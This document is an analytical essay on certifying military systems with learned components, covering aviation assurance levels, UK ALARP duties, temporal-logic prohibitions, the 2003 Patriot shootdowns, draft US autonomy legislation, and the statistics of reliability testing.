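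The reduction is reasonable if the operator has another source of information, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse. The team should also measure how well the check works, for instance by planting wrong labels in exercises and counting how many the operators catch, although the definition of category 4 does not require this.

### Design assurance levels in aviation

Civil aviation grades software by severity alone. Engineers identify what could go wrong with the aircraft, and the worst effect sets both a probability target for that failure and a design assurance level for software that could cause it. The usual figures for large aircraft are these:

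| Worst effect | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people aboard | Below 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major: possible injuries, much heavier crew workload | Below 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor: slightly heavier workload | Below 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
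| None | No target | E | 0 |

A fleet that flies 3 million hours a year would take 333 years to reach a billion hours, so no test programme could directly demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. For software, they instead meet the objectives DO-178C sets for each level, and the standard does not equate a level with any failure rate.

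A typical recogniser falls far short of the targets aviation sets for a component that nothing else backs up. If the drone encounters one tank an hour and its recogniser misses 0.6% of them, it would miss 0.006 tanks an hour, six times the target for a minor failure. The rest of the system has to compensate for the recogniser's errors, and designers often add a conventional monitor to do this.

Military regulators borrow these levels. Britain accepts DO-178C for weapons software, and Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, has aligned its requirements for electronic hardware with the levels, according to its *Revision to Defence Aviation Safety Design Requirements Manual (DASDRM)* (2026). The levels are poorly suited to functions whose errors hurt people outside the aircraft, such as target recognition, which the Airbus engineers put at level E. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated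 Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assign a recogniser of military and civilian vehicles to level D, which covers minor effects on the aircraft, while noting that its output may influence tactical decisions. Under 882E, such a function gets at least index 3 if the assessment includes harm to civilians, such as bus passengers.

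### The British approach

Britain starts from a legal duty. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023, Defence Standard 00-056), risks to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A risk is ALARP when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose better cameras for the drone fleet would cost £3 million and save one life, which economists value at £2 million for this purpose. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the cameras, but the ALARP test would probably require them, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. Time and operational effects can also count as costs, according to the ministry's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024).

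Tolerability is a separate test, because a team may make every practicable improvement and still have a risk that society would not accept. The team must then reduce the risk regardless of cost, which may mean not using the system for that purpose.

Defence Standard 00-055 sets six safety objectives for software, which the Ministry of Defence lists in *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for weapons. One objective is that confidence in the software must match its contribution to risk. Another is that suppliers must address the safety consequences of adaptive behaviour. Suppliers take the assurance levels from an existing standard, preferably IEC 61508, which comes from industrial control, or else DO-178C.

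Under ALARP, a team that has met every objective for its assurance level may still have to take another step if that step requires little money or effort. Such a step is often available for a learned component, such as collecting another thousand images and retraining. The duty can therefore lead a team to keep changing a model that an authority has already approved.

### "Globally at least equivalent"

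A learned component often replaces existing software or human judgement, and an authority could compare the new with the old instead of working from an assurance level. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from Britain's military aviation regulator, allows for this. Where AI replaces or supplements either one, the applicant must first ask whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning at least as good overall, though perhaps worse in some situations.

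If an army accepts image analysts who miss 2% of tanks, it seems inconsistent to refuse a recogniser that misses 0.6%. Refusing would also lead to more deaths, because the convoys would go on relying on the analysts. But the comparison holds only if the analysts' miss rate has been measured, the use stays the same, and the recogniser fails in similar ways to the analysts.

An army may have no baseline of human performance, because nobody records the tanks that analysts miss unless those tanks open fire. The team could ask analysts to label the passes it used to test the recogniser, but people in a test are rested and know they are being scored. Analysts who are unsure can also ask a colleague or send the drone round again, so a fair comparison has to cover whole tasks rather than single labels.

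A new component tends to be used more than what it replaces because it is cheap to run. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 civilian vehicles a month and mistake 2% of them for tanks, which is 20 errors. If a recogniser with half that error rate examines 20,000 civilian vehicles a month, it makes 200 errors and puts ten times as many civilians in danger.

Differences in the kinds of error are the hardest to deal with. If the recogniser misses 15% of the enemy's newest tanks, while analysts miss 2% of every type, the recogniser can be better on average and still miss the newest tank more than seven times as often. Analysts also make different mistakes from one another, whereas every drone in the fleet carries the same model and so has the same weaknesses. Requiring equivalence for each type of tank would be a better test than requiring it overall, but a much stricter one.

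Equivalence doesn't satisfy the ALARP duty either. If another month of data collection would halve the miss rate, matching the analysts is not enough. The argument works best when a learned component replaces an older automatic recogniser on the same drone, with the same crews and good records. The armed drone that fires unaided may have no predecessor to compare it with.

### The objection to grading code and review

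Assurance levels are based on a theory of why software fails. The Ministry of Defence's weapons code attributes failures to coding errors, or "bugs", which produce the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. It describes a rigorous development process as the only viable way to reduce the hazards. If this is right, more review at higher levels should leave fewer bugs. But a learned component can fail without a faulty line of code, and a reviewer would find the same routines for multiplying and adding numbers in a good model and a bad one.

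This undermines the difference between the two classifications of the drone. Going from index 3 to index 1 adds analyses of design and code. These would cover the code that determines when the drone returns home, but in the recogniser they would cover almost everything except the parameters that determine what counts as a tank. In-depth testing is the task most likely to expose the mislabelled bus, and 882E describes it in the same words for indices 1, 2 and 3. The armed drone could therefore go through far more review than the advisory one without the review producing much more evidence about its labels.

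DO-178C has a similar weakness. At level A, tests must exercise every condition in every decision in the code. A neural network's code contains few decisions, so a handful of images may achieve full coverage.

Grading is still useful. Code surrounds the model, and a bug in the routine that crops the images could ruin every label. The Military Aviation Authority also warns that nobody can test AI in all foreseeable conditions, and that such testing is no substitute for development assurance. The objection is to the tasks attached to each grade, so it still makes sense to demand more evidence for the armed drone.

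### Proposed replacements

One proposal is to keep the grades and change the tasks. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reports that a US Army aviation safety office thinks current safety requirements are probably unsuited to AI. The office has begun to revise its criteria for severity, software control and level of rigour, and lists AI among the subjects for 882F. Its safety concerns include whether the training data cover dangerous situations, how much of a model developers may remove to make it smaller (pruning), and whether testing is independent of training. Tasks based on these concerns could be graded. For the recogniser, index 3 might require 500 test passes over tanks in total, and index 1 might require 500 over each type of tank, plus a trial with decoys.

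Mutuel also recommends a different hazard analysis, system-theoretic process analysis. Engineers ask whether an action could be unsafe in context because it is missing, happens at all, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or stops too soon. A convoy warning could be absent, false, ten seconds late, or still on the screen after the tank has gone. None of these requires a component to have failed, so the method suits a learned model, which can behave unsafely without a bug. Engineers can use the analysis to identify hazards and generate test cases, but they still have to decide how much testing is enough, and Mutuel calls such methods an incomplete solution.

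Other proposals classify the technology as well as the harm it could cause. ISO/IEC TR 5469, international guidance published in 2024, sorts AI components by whether existing safety standards can apply to them fully, partly or not at all. In a critical examination of that guidance, the safety researcher Peter Bernard Ladkin considers it an open question how to verify and validate such components in safety-critical use.

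Sridhar and colleagues grade criticality, autonomy and model complexity on separate scales. Their vehicle recogniser gets level D for criticality, a middling grade for autonomy and the top grade for complexity, so it needs extensive validation despite its low criticality. This improves on a single grade because a neural network is harder to check than a simple formula, even when the possible harm is the same.

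The method then scores development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management, and combines the results into a weighted total out of 100. A total of 80 to 89 counts as "strong assurance" and anything below 60 as "insufficient". With equal weights, a system that scored 55 on verification and 95 on the other three would total 85 and still count as strong. For a weapon, an authority should at least set a separate minimum score for verification.

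## Behaviours the system must never exhibit

Whatever a function's assurance level, someone must specify what the evidence has to show. Most of the vehicle recogniser's requirements so far have been performance targets, such as missing at most one tank in 100. A prohibited behaviour is an action or state that the system is required never to produce, such as releasing a weapon outside the area where a commander has authorised attacks.

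Testers need many passes to find out whether the recogniser meets its performance target, because one missed tank does not breach it. But a single release outside the area breaches the prohibition, however many correct releases follow. Computer scientists call a requirement like this prohibition a safety property, meaning that a recording that stops at the moment of a breach is enough to prove the breach occurred. The name is a little misleading, since "never show two labels for one vehicle" is also a safety property, though nobody may be hurt if the drone breaks it.

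Prohibitions are no use without performance targets beside them. A drone that stays in its crate breaks none of them.

### What "never" can mean

Sometimes engineers can exclude a behaviour by construction. An unarmed drone cannot release a weapon, whatever label its recogniser produces. Similarly, a route planner that can only choose from routes staff have already checked cannot plan a route through a hospital's airspace. Such exclusions apply only to the configuration that the engineers examined, and soldiers have changed that configuration on many unarmed drones by attaching grenades.

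More often, engineers can exclude a behaviour only under stated assumptions. The planned route may avoid the hospital, but a strong wind or a false satellite position can still put the drone over it. The requirement might then be that the drone never enters the zone while the wind is below 15 metres per second and the position error is below 100 metres. Engineers may be able to prove this, but someone still has to check that the wind is below the limit on the day of the flight.

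The weakest meaning of "never" is that the behaviour is rarer than a stated rate, such as once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 200 drones that each fly 500 hours a year would reach that total annually, so a drone could be expected to enter a forbidden zone about once a year. That may be acceptable, but most commanders would not take "never" to mean this.

A usable requirement specifies whether "never" means that the behaviour is impossible under stated assumptions or that it occurs no more often than a stated rate. Otherwise, a customer who thought the behaviour was impossible may receive a system that exhibits it at a low rate.

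### Deriving prohibitions from hazards

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis that Mutuel recommends, is a more systematic way to identify prohibitions than listing them from memory, because people tend to remember the last accident. As Nancy Leveson and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018), analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid, such as civilian deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a weapon heading for something other than an authorised target. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. On the armed drone, the operator commands the mission computer, which commands the autopilot and the weapon release, and the camera and satellite receiver send information back.

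The analysts ask the method's questions about unsafe actions for each command. For example, the "attack" command starts an attack run that ends with the release of a weapon.

| The command is unsafe if | Situation | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The drone is outside the authorised area | Never release outside the authorised area |
| Withheld | A tank is about to fire on a convoy that has no other protection | Never leave the convoy undefended against a tank |
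| Mistimed | The image is ten seconds old, and a bus now stands where the tank was | Never release on an image more than one second old |
| Prolonged | The operator has aborted the attack | Never continue an attack after an abort |

Other commands lead to other rules. For example, if the autopilot turns away from the hospital two seconds late, or not at all, the drone flies over it. The resulting rule is that the drone must never enter the keep-out zone.

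The analysts then look for ways each unsafe command could arise. For example, the mission computer might continue an attack because an enemy has jammed the radio link and the abort never arrives. Every component is working as designed in this case, so a search for broken parts would probably miss it.

The method cannot show that the list is complete. Two teams may well produce different lists, and neither list will include probabilities. The method also produces conflicting rules, because requiring a drone to defend the convoy favours attacking when a more cautious drone would wait for a better image.

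### Writing the prohibitions in temporal logic

English sentences about time are often ambiguous. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. In the table below, G means "at every moment", → means "if the left side is true, so is the right", and ¬ means "not". F≤0.5 means "at some moment in the next half second", and W means "until, if ever".

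| In plain words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Never enter the keep-out zone, a circle of 2 km around the hospital | G (distance ≥ 2 km) |
| Never release outside the authorised area | G (release → inside) |
| Never continue an attack after an abort | G (abort → F≤0.5 (¬attack W new order)) |

The last formula requires the drone to stop attacking within half a second of any abort and not to attack again until it gets a new order. A simpler version, G (abort → G ¬attack), would forbid the drone from ever attacking again after an abort.

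The questions people must settle to use the notation matter more than the notation itself. "Inside" could refer to the drone's position or to where the weapon lands, and a bomb released 50 metres inside the boundary may land well beyond it. "Attack" cannot include a bomb that is already falling, because no drone could then obey the rule.

The hardest word to define is "abort". If it means that the operator pressed the button, a drone that keeps attacking because jamming blocked the signal breaks the rule. If it means that the drone received the signal, the same drone complies. The team could treat two seconds without a radio link as an abort, but then an enemy with a jammer could stop every attack.

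A formula is either true or false of a recorded flight, called a trace. Signal temporal logic, a version for measured quantities such as distance, also gives a margin, which is how far the trace was from breaking the rule. For the keep-out zone, the margin is the drone's smallest distance from the hospital minus 2 km. Suppose the drone's closest distances on the three legs of a flight are 5, 3.1 and 2.4 km. The smallest is 2.4 km, so the margin is 0.4 km. A negative margin means a breach, so if the drone had come as close as 1.8 km, the margin would have been −0.2 km.

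The team can compare this margin with the errors in the recording. Suppose the recorded position may be wrong by up to 100 metres. If the recorder takes one reading a second and the drone flies at 40 metres per second, the drone could also have come up to 20 metres closer between readings. These errors total at most 120 metres, which is less than the 400-metre margin, so the drone stayed outside the zone. The team could not have been sure of this with a margin of 100 metres.

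A comfortable margin on one flight does not establish anything about the next flight, in a stronger wind, and proving a property for all possible flights is a separate task. Margins for different rules are also hard to compare. If the drone must stop attacking within 0.5 seconds of an abort and stops in 0.3, it has 0.2 seconds to spare, but this cannot be compared directly with a margin of 0.4 km for the zone. Engineers can divide each margin by its limit, which gives 40% for the abort and 20% for the zone, but this is only a convention.

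### "Never attack a civilian"

The most important prohibition is also easy to write: G (attack → ¬civilian). The trouble is that no sensor measures "civilian".

"Civilian" describes a person's legal status. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, civilians are broadly those who do not belong to the armed forces, and they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The same man in the same pickup may therefore be a lawful target in the morning and protected in the afternoon. The law also forbids making civilians the object of an attack, but tolerates incidental harm to them that is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A requirement to "never harm a civilian" would thus be stricter than the law.

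Developers have to replace "civilian" with something the drone can compute, and the obvious candidate is the recogniser's label. The rule becomes G (attack → label = tank), which programmers can enforce with a line of code and test in the ordinary way. This stops the drone from attacking anything not labelled a tank, but still allows it to destroy a bus that the recogniser has mislabelled as one. The rule therefore no longer guarantees that the drone will never attack civilians, because that now depends on the recogniser's error rate.

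In the independent test described earlier, the recogniser gave false warnings on 6 of 1,000 passes over civilian vehicles. If the armed drone attacks on the same evidence and flies over 10,000 civilian vehicles in a campaign, it will attack about 60 of them. The expected number would fall below one only if the error rate were below 1 in 10,000, a sixtieth of the rate in the test.

Even the figure of 60 holds only if the campaign resembles the test. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain, for example when developers train a model in forest and an army uses it in desert. Their position paper does not estimate how often this happens, but the warning applies to the woodland example.

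Commanders can reduce the expected number of wrongful attacks by adding prohibitions that the drone can check, such as a ban on attacks within 500 metres of any building on the map or on any road open to traffic. If these rules reduce the number of civilian vehicles the drone could attack from 10,000 to 200, the expected number of wrongful attacks falls from 60 to 1.2. To get the same result by improving the model, developers would have to cut its error rate by a factor of 50. However, the rules also stop the drone from attacking tanks parked beside houses. They may also fail to protect civilians if the army's information is wrong, for example if refugees use a road that it believes is closed.

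### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, and killed all three men aboard. Patriot had no learned component and classified objects by rules that people had written, so the case shows a difficulty with prohibitions that exists even without machine learning.

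The crews were never to fire on friendly forces and never to let a missile through. The danger of letting one through was well known. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in its software made a Patriot battery search for the missile in the wrong part of the sky.

The two rules conflict only because classification is uncertain. A battery that could always tell an aircraft from a missile would obey both, but under uncertainty, a classification rule that flags more missiles will also flag more aircraft.

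The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, described how this happened to the Tornado. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles in use worldwide. The board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew checked for the radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft and got none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

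The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. In practice, the rule "never fire on a friend" had become something like "fire only at an object that meets the missile criteria and does not reply", and the friendly Tornado met both conditions. Similarly, the drone can comply with its rule about labels and still destroy a bus.

According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had really been a missile, waiting might have killed them. No rule requiring a delay would have been safe in both cases.

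In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of Patriot's nine ballistic missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Coalition aircraft had meanwhile flown 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot deployments. The system therefore had millions of opportunities to misclassify a friendly aircraft, and even a very unlikely failure could be expected to occur. Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would produce 0.05 shootdowns on average, so it would probably have revealed nothing.

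The reviewers also criticised how the army operated Patriot. The procedures were largely automatic and the crews had learned to trust the software. This would have made sense under a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1. The reviewers wanted better identification of friendly aircraft, better shared information and more control by operators.

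Giving operators more control is a reasonable remedy, but the Tornado's crew died after operators had decided to fire, so it can only help if operators also have better information or more time. The requirements should also have ranked the two prohibitions for each situation. For example, an army might let the battery fire automatically when several missiles are approaching, but require confirmation from a second source before it fires on a single object. If the requirements contain two absolute prohibitions and no ranking, the person who sets the classification criteria makes that choice, perhaps years before the battery is used and without realising that they are choosing between the lives of pilots and the lives of soldiers on the ground.

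### Prohibitions set by law and policy

Legislators also write prohibitions, but they rarely specify which sense of "never" they mean. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 that includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft, reproduced in *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), would forbid three uses of AI or autonomy unless another statute allowed them.

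The clearest ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon could comply by designing its systems so that no software output can start a launch without a human decision, and an inspector could check this without measuring any error rate. Because the ban covers only the decision, an AI system could still give a president a false warning of incoming missiles. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, so AI could also help to choose targets.

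The ban on lethal force is much harder to apply. It forbids autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons that, as Liang notes, has lacked a clear definition. The headline of Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the ban, because the draft would permit a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself if the level of human judgment were appropriate. The remaining ban, on monitoring or targeting people in the United States, exempts activities that comply with applicable law, so it seems to add little to existing limits.

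The draft partly specifies what human judgment requires. Liang lists requirements that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its action, and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. These are close to the abort rule for the drone, and a team could turn them into formulas and test them. However, the draft defines "ultimate human responsibility" as including the ability to terminate the use of force "when appropriate given system design". A supplier whose missile ignores all signals after launch could argue that termination is not appropriate to its design. A stricter text would specify until what point an abort must work and what the weapon must do if it loses its link.

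The draft's general policy and reviews do not apply to operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, though the three bans still do. Patriot appears to be one such weapon. Under another clause, the section must not be read as preventing the rapid deployment of military AI in a crisis or war, which is when commanders would be most tempted to set a prohibition aside.

The committee's draft was not law in early December 2026. Senators withdrew a motion to take it up on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing it with a bill that the full House had passed. The House committee's version had only told the Pentagon to update its directive, giving fewer details and deferring more to the Pentagon. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026)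 reports that the House Armed Services Committee released a final version of the bill on 8 December. The June prohibitions need to be checked against that version before anyone relies on them. The directive may change too, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite it.

In the cover note to JSP 936, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) declines to list systems that do or do not comply with its policies, arguing that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver safely and responsibly, but it gives no examples and thinks it much more likely that teams can modify a concept to allow meaningful human control. MOD is firmer on nuclear weapons. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI promised that humans would keep political control of them however the country used AI.

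MOD has a good argument for most systems. Hazard analysis shows that the same command can be safe in one situation and unsafe in another, and a list of forbidden systems would encourage suppliers to rename their products. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also object to labels such as "fully autonomous". They propose extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to function, carries its risks, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only by advising. Their proposal would cover both the target-finding drone and the armed one, but it would not forbid either.

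A list of prohibited behaviours works better where an inspector can recognise what is forbidden without judging how well it was built, such as a connection between a model and a nuclear launch. Without a list, each British team has to derive its own prohibitions and persuade an assessor that none is missing. Someone outside the team should do the hazard analysis, or at least repeat it, as with the search for defeaters.

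## What tests and proofs can establish

Once a team has written its targets and prohibitions, it must check whether the system meets the targets and obeys the prohibitions. Testers can run the system many times and count the failures to estimate how often it fails in similar conditions. Sometimes engineers can also prove mathematically that no input within stated limits makes a model break a rule. Testing alone can rarely show this, because testers cannot try every input. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the model, so someone still has to check that the description matches the drone.

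### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the drone has an unknown probability p of missing a tank on any one pass. The probability that it detects the tank on all of n independent passes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 1% and n is 300. If testers see no misses in 300 passes, they can therefore reject a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

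The same rule works for failures per hour. Testers need about 30,000 hours without a breach to show that the drone enters the keep-out zone less than once in 10,000 hours. A fleet of 200 drones that each fly 500 hours a year would take just under four months to fly that long. Testers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion hours, the target for catastrophic failures of an airliner.

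"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were at or above the limit, at most 5% of such tests would finish without a failure. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. To give a probability for the rate, the team also has to say how likely it thought each rate was before the test.

Every failure during the test raises the number of trials needed. For a miss rate below 1%, again with 95% confidence, the approximate numbers are these:

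| Misses during the test | Passes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 |
| 1 | 475 |
| 2 | 630 |
| 3 | 775 |

This weakens the safety case for the convoy drone. Its recogniser is allowed a miss rate of at most 1%, and it missed 3 tanks in 500 passes, or 0.6%. But a recogniser with a true miss rate of 1% would do at least that well in about a quarter of such tests. With 95% confidence, the test shows only that the true rate is below about 1.5%. The evidence is weaker still for the enemy's newest tank, which was tested in only 20 passes. Even if the recogniser had detected it every time, the test could not have ruled out a miss rate of 13%.

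An authority should therefore specify a confidence level along with the limit. Otherwise a supplier can benefit from testing less. A recogniser that misses 2% of tanks has a 36% chance of completing 50 passes without a miss, but almost no chance of completing 500 without one.

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

In the early 1990s, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish failure rates as low as life-critical software requires. The target for catastrophic failures is around one in a billion hours, and the zero-failure bound shows that a statistical claim about so low a rate needs billions of hours of testing. Even 10,000 copies of the software running day and night would take 34 years, and all of them would need realistic inputs.

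The conclusion follows only if there is no shortcut, so Butler and Finelli examined two possible ones. One is a reliability growth model, in which developers record how the time between failures lengthens as they fix bugs, fit a curve to the record and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli found that this still requires too much testing. Intuitively, a curve fitted to failures that occur every few hundred hours is poor evidence about failures that occur once in a billion hours.

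The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, and each program fails in one hour out of 100,000. If the failures are independent, both programs fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Testers could check each program separately in about 300,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. But they would also have to show that the failures are independent, which at these rates takes as much testing as the original problem. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts.

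Learned components have the same difficulty. Suppose the drone has a camera and a radar, each with its own recogniser, and each recogniser misses one tank in 100. If the misses are independent, both recognisers miss the same one tank in 10,000. But if one tank in ten stands under trees and all the misses happen there, each recogniser misses 10% of the tanks under trees. Even if their errors have nothing else in common, both miss 1% of those tanks. That is one in 1,000 of all tanks, ten times the rate for independent misses.

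The software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood similarly found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are relatively modest. As he and Lorenzo Strigini illustrated in 1993, people who know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it roughly an even chance of surviving the next 1,000.

Testers can still measure a recogniser against a 1% limit, which takes a few hundred passes. The argument applies to claims that the whole drone, including its learned component, causes a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours.

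### Adding what engineers knew before the test

The infeasibility argument leaves out what engineers usually know besides the test results. They may have reviewed the design, proved some of its properties and watched earlier versions in use. With Bayesian statistics, they can use this knowledge to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities with the test results.

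The objection is that nobody can honestly give a probability for every possible rate. Littlewood, Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. A team using it makes only a limited statement about its beliefs, and the method assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement.

Say the limit for entering the keep-out zone is once in 10,000 hours. Before the test, the team is 90% confident that the true rate is no more than once in a million hours, and makes no further statement. The least favourable case puts the whole 90% at exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above the limit, because a drone just above the limit is the unacceptable drone most likely to survive a test. After 7,500 hours without a breach, the two possibilities have these weights:

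- acceptable: 0.9 × e^(−7,500/1,000,000) ≈ 0.893
- unacceptable: 0.1 × e^(−7,500/10,000) ≈ 0.047

The probability that the drone is acceptable is now 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%. The team has needed a quarter of the 30,000 hours. The saving depends heavily on how confident it was at the start:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most a hundredth of the limit | Hours needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Hours needed for a limit of 1 in a billion |
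|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 30,000 | 3 billion |
| 90% | 7,500 | 750 million |
| 95% | None | None |

The reply therefore works only for modest limits. A team that starts out 90% confident still needs 750 million hours of testing to support a claim of one in a billion, while a team that starts at 95% needs no test but bases its claim entirely on its prior judgement. That judgement is harder to defend for learned components, because a clean code review reveals almost nothing about what a model has learned and few similar models have long service records.

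Teams can still gain a lot from measuring reliability where they can. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Rob Ashmore of Dstl shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He infers that standards are unlikely to make it an explicit objective, so a team that only follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. He links this to Britain's ALARP duty. A team can hardly judge whether a better camera is worth £3 million unless it knows roughly how many errors the camera would prevent.

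### When 500 passes are not 500 trials

The zero-failure bound assumes that trials are independent. The ten images that the drone takes on one pass are not independent, because they show the same vehicle in the same light, so the convoy requirement counts passes rather than images. But separate passes may not be independent either. Suppose the testers could borrow only 25 tanks and flew over each one 20 times. If unusual paint makes one tank hard to recognise, the recogniser may miss it on most of those 20 passes.

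Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials in each group and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 500 passes are equivalent to 500 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 48 independent ones. With no misses, they would show a miss rate below about 6%, not 0.6%. Flying 100 passes over each tank would bring the total to 2,500, equivalent to only about 50 independent passes, so the testers would learn far more by borrowing another 25 tanks.

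Enemies make the assumption even less secure. An enemy who finds a paint scheme that defeats the recogniser will put it on every tank, and the misses will then occur together.

### The Air Force targeting model of 2021

The bound also assumes that the test conditions resemble those in which the army will use the system. In December 2021 a US Air Force general described what can happen when the two differ. The first report appears to be *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) credited to Defense One on 13 December.

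Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that did well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the program received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

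The 90% figure Simpson described was the program's confidence in its own answers, not the developers' expectation or an earlier test result. Many recognisers produce such a figure with each label. It is well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 labels given 90% confidence are right. In this case, only about 25 were right. An operator told to double-check every label below 80% would have missed most of the wrong ones. A model's own confidence is therefore poor protection against unfamiliar conditions unless testers have checked it in such conditions.

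Simpson blamed the training data. Defense One cites the researcher Missy Cummings, who calls an algorithm brittle if it cannot cope with conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Too many training images from one vantage point can make an algorithm brittle. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph more pedestrians, but an air force can't easily get pictures of Russian missiles from a new angle.

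The episode is limited evidence. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Simpson's account does not show which change lowered the accuracy. He gave rough figures in a talk, without the number of images. Military Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test. The case does show that a good result under one set of conditions can be nearly worthless under another, so running many trials cannot make up for running the wrong ones.

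According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven, the American military's main program for finding objects in imagery, was roughly 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility, which a commander planning a winter operation could not have learned from the overall figure alone.

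### When the model changes between tests

The third assumption is that the system stays the same. If developers retrain the recogniser after 20,000 failure-free flight hours and then log another 10,000, they cannot simply claim 30,000 for the retrained model, although some of the earlier evidence may still be relevant to it.

Repeated testing causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, all of which miss 1% of tanks, and tests each on 300 passes. Each model has only a 5% chance of finishing without a miss, but the chance that at least one will is about 63%. If the developer submits that model and reports only its result, the authority sees apparently strong evidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Developers can also fit a model to the test, even unintentionally, by adjusting it repeatedly until it passes the same set of images.

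### What US guidance asks of testers

American rules for operational testing, in which military users try a system in realistic conditions, address several of these problems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent test data set that the developers never see. None of its items may appear in the data used for training, tuning or the developers' own tests. In the manual, as in the MOD's directive, "test data" alone means data that the developers also see, so it provides a weaker check.

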